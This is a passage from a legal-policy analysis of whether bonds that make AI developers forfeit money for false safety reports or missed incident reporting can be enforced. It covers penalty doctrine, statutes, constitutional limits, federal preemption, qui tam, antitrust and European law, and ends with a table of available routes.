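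A developer could likewise offer $30 million to the first person who proves that it left a test run out of a published report. The developer would be buying information, so the penalty rule should not apply. The trust could hold the remaining $170 million.

### Who can sue, and who can sign?

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. An employee who isn't named in the bond would have to show that the parties meant people in that position to have enforceable rights, so the bond should say this expressly. It should also let the beneficiary or trustee sue, in case the employee drops out. If a charitable trust holds the money, the state's attorney general can usually ask a court to enforce the trust's terms too.

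In the gambling-board case, the executive had no authority to bind the company, so he owed the $100,000 himself. A $1 billion bond needs a formal decision by the developer's board to bind the company.

Directors can decide to post a bond. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, courts rarely second-guess directors who are honest, informed and free of conflicts. Minutes showing that the board had considered the premium, the chance of forfeiture and the likely commercial benefit would help defeat a shareholder's claim that the board had wasted money. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic have even more discretion, since they must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Directors who signed a bond whose terms they already expected to break would have a much weaker defence.

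### A condition of selling to the government

Governments routinely ask their suppliers for bonds. Since 1935, the federal Miller Act has required contractors to post bonds for larger public building projects. A state's contract with an AI supplier could similarly require a bond to back the example's five promises, without the state passing a law on AI.

The penalty rule still limits what the state can collect. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a company selling dried eggs to the government missed the deadline to have them ready for inspection but had them ready in time for shipment. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreed charge for lateness because that delay could not have caused the government any loss. A state therefore needs to base the forfeiture on its own likely costs. If it spends $50 million a year on a model, it might reasonably estimate that a false safety report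 would cost it $10 million in new tests, disruption and switching. With twenty buyers on similar contracts, the developer would stand to lose $200 million in total. Each buyer could show a loss of its own, but the developer would have to negotiate twenty agreements.

A government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but courts have limited that freedom. In 1986 the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate them. In 1993 it let a Massachusetts agency impose a labour agreement on contractors cleaning up Boston Harbor, because the agency was managing its own project. A bond on the model that a state buys looks like the Boston case, but extending it to everything the developer releases anywhere looks more like the Wisconsin case.

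Federal buyers can also use the False Claims Act, under which a supplier that knowingly deceives the government can owe three times the loss plus civil penalties. *The False Claims Act's Shifting Landscape Amidst the Surge of AI* (Jonsson, 2025) reports that lawyers at a DLA Piper webinar thought the act now covers false certifications about what an AI system can do. If they are right, it should also cover a false certification about a safety test, provided the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay.

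### Bonds that a statute requires

The New York court added in *City of Rye* that the city's bond would undoubtedly have been enforceable if a statute had authorised it. The U.S. Supreme Court had enforced a bond required by statute in *Clark v. Barnard* (1883). In 1869 Rhode Island allowed a railway company to extend its line, on condition that it posted a $100,000 bond to finish by the start of 1872. The company didn't finish, and the parties admitted that the state had lost nothing. The Supreme Court still awarded the state the full $100,000. It reasoned that since the state could never have suffered a measurable loss, the legislature must have meant the company to pay the whole sum.

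On much the same facts, the two courts drew opposite conclusions from the absence of a loss. The court with no statute to apply concluded that the bond was an unlawful penalty, while the court applying a statute concluded that the legislature had intended a penalty.

Later cases applied the same principle to smaller breaches. In *United States v. Dieckerhoff* (1906), an importer had given a bond so that it could take goods away before customs officers examined them. The bond required it to return any package on request or pay double the package's value. It failed to return one worth $184.56. The government conceded it could prove no loss, but the U.S. Supreme Court still ordered the importer to pay $369.12. In *Lyman v. Perlmutter* (New York Court of Appeals, 1901), a seller of alcohol forfeited a $500 bond for an offence that carried a $50 penalty. The court thought this severity would make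 sureties more careful about whom they guaranteed.

A legislature has to make its intention clear, however. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Zerbey* (1926) concerned a man with a permit to sell alcohol for purposes other than drinking, who had posted a $100,000 bond to obey every law on the subject. The government alleged that he had kept no proper records and had sold alcohol for drinking, and it demanded the full sum. The court refused, because officials had written the bond form under a general power and it could not believe that they meant a single missing record to cost $100,000. It held that the bond covered only the taxes, penalties and other liabilities that the man owed.

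A statute on safety bonds should therefore list each event that triggers forfeiture, set the amount owed for it, and state that the developer owes that amount whether or not anyone suffered a loss. Modern environmental laws require mine and oil well operators to post bonds, but those bonds mostly pay for cleanup. The old railway, customs and liquor bonds are closer precedents for forfeiting money when a developer breaches a duty but causes no damage that needs repair.

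A legislature also needs a permission that it can make conditional on the bond, as Rhode Island did with the right to build a railway. According to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, from January 2027 a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in Illinois, and could owe $1,000 a day without one. Illinois could amend its law to require developers to file proof of a bond with the statement.

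### Constitutional limits on a compulsory bond

The courts decided those cases long before most of the modern law on penalties developed. A compulsory bond today would have to satisfy several constitutional rules, most of which restrain governments, not private parties.

*Due process* requires fair notice of what the law forbids and a fair hearing before a neutral judge. A trigger such as "inadequate safeguards" might be too vague to give fair notice. Freezing $200 million before a hearing is easier to justify when the developer has already handed the money over and a lawyer has screened the claim, but the hearing must follow soon. The judges cannot profit from a forfeiture. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the mayor who tried the case earned a fee only if he found the defendant guilty. If a statute used a private panel, a public agency would probably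 need the power to review the panel's decisions.

The Excessive Fines Clause bars governments from imposing punishments that are grossly disproportionate to the offence. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the federal government tried to take $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to declare that he was carrying it out of the country. The Supreme Court ruled against the government, partly because the highest fine for the offence under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The clause has applied to the states since 2019. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the clause protects companies, but California's highest court has applied the proportionality test to a tobacco company, considering its ability to pay.

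A developer would point out that $200 million is 200 times the maximum fine in SB 53 for one false statement. If California required bonds, it should raise that fine or explain in the statute why a forfeiture has to be larger. The explanation could cite the company's size and what the company might gain, which courts may find more persuasive than an estimate of a catastrophe that did not happen. Forfeiting the full $1 billion over an incident report that was one day late would be almost impossible to defend.

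The *right to a jury* could cause the most trouble for a fast panel. An administrative judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a fund manager and his firm to pay $300,000 for securities fraud. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge resembled a common-law claim of fraud. An accusation that a developer hid test results also resembles fraud, so a federal agency would probably have to sue in court for the $200 million and might wait years for a verdict. Duties unknown to the common law, such as reporting an incident within 72 hours, may be easier for an agency to enforce without going to court.

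The Seventh Amendment right to a civil jury does not bind state courts. California has its own jury right, but in 2020 the state's Supreme Court held that this right did not cover government suits for civil penalties under two consumer-protection laws. A developer that volunteers a bond can also give up a jury by agreeing to arbitration. Agreeing to let a judge decide would not be enough, because California courts do not enforce such a promise if it is signed before a dispute arises.

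### Can a government punish a misleading safety report?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make companies speak. Courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require a business to disclose plain facts about its products, but much stricter about rules that require it to express opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and policed hate speech and other disputed categories, because the reports would reveal the companies' views on controversial subjects.

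A legislature could probably require a developer to publish how many times it ran a test and what the model scored. It would have a weaker legal basis for making the developer declare whether the remaining risk was acceptable. So the claims that are easiest to check are also the easiest to require by law.

The law also limits how a state can punish false statements. Governments may punish fraud, but when the Supreme Court let Illinois pursue a dishonest fundraiser in 2003, it stressed that the state had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraiser knew the statements were false. Under the example bond, the developer forfeits $200 million for any material mismatch between the report and the log, whatever the cause. If a state copied that term, the developer's lawyers would probably challenge it, arguing that companies would publish less for fear of being punished for honest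 mistakes. The state could reduce that risk by penalising the failure to file an accurate copy of the log, rather than the wording of a safety report, and by reserving the larger forfeiture for proven deceit.

Contracts are safer here as well. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect newspapers from paying damages for naming a source after promising not to. The newspapers had chosen the restriction themselves, as a developer does when it signs a private bond.

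### Federal law against state law

Congress could override a state's bond requirement but has not yet done so. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, lists many bills but only one enacted law, which concerns sexual images published without consent.

The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI regulation without a statute. In a December 2025 executive order, the president told the Justice Department to create a task force that would challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) notes that the order does not itself invalidate any state law. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would displace state laws like Colorado's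 AI Act. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court could rule on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the privacy group's view that neither the president nor the commission has the power to displace state laws this way. That generally seems right for the president, who can't repeal a state law by order. An agency can displace state law only within the authority Congress has given it.

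In June, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would have restricted state laws for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed it as written, California could probably no longer require a bond on the example's reporting, access and incident promises. But the bill would not affect general law or state purchasing, so a private bond or a purchasing condition should still be allowed.

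Trahan's summary of 19 November differs from the bill's text. As Broadband Breakfast describes the summary, federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep or pass more protective rules. A compulsory bond would presumably count as more protective. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the sponsors are rewriting the bill, so a state legislature that acts now cannot know which version it will face.

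Even without a federal statute, the Justice Department or a developer could argue that a state bond unduly burdens interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. A bond that treats local and outside developers alike would have a good chance of surviving the challenge.

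### Is *qui tam* still constitutional?

The *qui tam* provisions of the False Claims Act, which let private people sue for the government, are constitutional for now. In September 2024 Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to strike them down, in a case brought by the whistleblower Clarissa Zafirov. She held that people who sue for the government act as federal officers, who under the Constitution must be appointed by the president, a court or a head of department. Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that she drew on doubts raised by Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett. The Eleventh Circuit has since upheld the provisions.

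An appeals court unanimously vacated her ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that whistleblowers who sue are not officers because they do not hold a continuing position, as Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains. Four other appeals courts had already rejected the same challenge. But the court sent the case back for the judge to consider whether *qui tam* takes away the president's executive power and duty to see that the laws are carried out, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026). Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that similar challenges are pending in two more appeals courts. With three justices already doubtful, the Supreme Court may well take up the question.

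The outcome matters only for a federal bond law that lets employees sue on the government's behalf. Congress could avoid the risk by having an agency bring the claim and pay the employee a share, as the SEC does, but no one would pursue a well-founded claim if the agency declined to act. The disputed clauses concern the federal executive, so they would not stop a state from allowing such suits. An employee who claims under a private bond is enforcing a contract and does not act for a government.

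### Could rivals sign the same bond?

A developer may refuse to post a bond unless its rivals do too, but an agreement between competitors can break antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed bond that takes effect only when named rivals sign would be direct evidence, so the companies would have to defend its terms.

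Developers could not defend their agreement just by arguing that it made people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. Courts do accept joint standards that help customers judge a product without limiting competition much. A shared promise to report test results accurately fits that description well. The access promise is riskier because it makes every developer wait twenty business days before a release. A joint promise to withhold certain models entirely, or to boycott companies that had not posted a bond, would be riskier still.

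The developers could reduce the antitrust risk by letting an independent body write the promises and negotiate with each developer separately. The developers should not exchange release dates or prices, and any newcomer should be able to join on the same terms. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and say whether it intends to object, but that would not prevent a private lawsuit.

Dario Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a bond on truthful reporting. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks have filed an amendment to the annual defence bill,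 covering collaboration over AI security risks. The text in the Congressional Record takes its definition of antitrust law from a 2015 act that protects companies sharing information about cyber threats. That kind of protection might not cover a joint bond. A statute requiring every large developer to post a bond would remove most of the antitrust problem, because the developers would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves.

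### What evidence may the employee use?

Test logs are usually trade secrets, and nearly every employee has signed a confidentiality agreement. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not mention private panels. An employee could first take the logs to a lawyer, but the bond's release from confidentiality agreements should also cover trade secrets.

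The release would cover only the developer's own secrets. Some tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons belong to outside evaluators, who keep the questions private so that nobody can train a model on them. Others may involve classified information, which the developer has no power to release. Since the panel does not need the questions, evaluators should agree in their contracts to let it see the scores and dates.

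Illinois's compulsory audits could produce useful evidence from 2028, but METR notes that developers may restrict copying and require auditors to work on site and sign confidentiality agreements. A claimant would see only the redacted report, though the bond could require the developer to give the panel the full version. METR also finds that one of Illinois's new whistleblower protections does not specify who must receive the disclosure. An Illinois employee who reported a violation of the act to a bond's panel might therefore have protection that SB 53 does not clearly give.

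### Europe and Britain

Contractual penalties are easier to enforce under European law. French courts enforce them but can reduce a sum that is manifestly excessive. German companies often settle disputes over misleading advertising by promising a rival or a consumer group a fixed payment for each repetition, an arrangement close to a safety bond. Germany's commercial code bars merchants, unlike other parties, from asking a court to reduce an excessive penalty. But in 2008 the country's highest civil court used the general duty of good faith to cut a penalty of more than €53 million to €200,000.

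The European Union has less need for bonds where its AI Act already covers a developer's duties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, three times the forfeiture for a false report. If a single member country made bonds compulsory, its law might conflict with the act, which is meant to set common rules.

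Britain has the more generous penalty rule from 2015 but no law on frontier developers like California's. Parliament could require a bond without facing an American-style jury right or free-speech doctrine, although human rights law would still require a fair hearing and some proportion between the breach and the loss. Private bonds under English law need no new legislation.

### Which routes are open?

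The ratings below are for the United States as the law stands in December 2026.

| Route | Rating | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward for proof of a false report | Possible now | A clear offer that the developer's board has approved |
| Contract or government purchase with a forfeiture based on the buyer's likely loss | Possible now | A written estimate of the loss, made before signing |
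| Private contract to forfeit $200 million | Possible with careful drafting | English law, arbitration and a beneficiary with a real interest in the promise |
| Trust that pays a testing charity after a breach | Possible with careful drafting | An irrevocable trust and no separate promise to perform, with some risk that a court treats it as a penalty |
| The same bond for several rivals | Possible with careful drafting | An independent body to write the terms, and no agreement on prices or release dates |
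| Government purchase with a forfeiture far above the buyer's loss | Needs legislation | A statute that authorises the penalty |
| Compulsory bond under state law | Needs legislation | Listed triggers, proportionate sums and no conflicting act of Congress |
| Compulsory bond under federal law | Needs legislation | The same precision, and probably a jury trial for claims that resemble fraud |
| Right for employees to sue for money owed to a government | Needs legislation | For a federal law, courts that continue to uphold *qui tam* |
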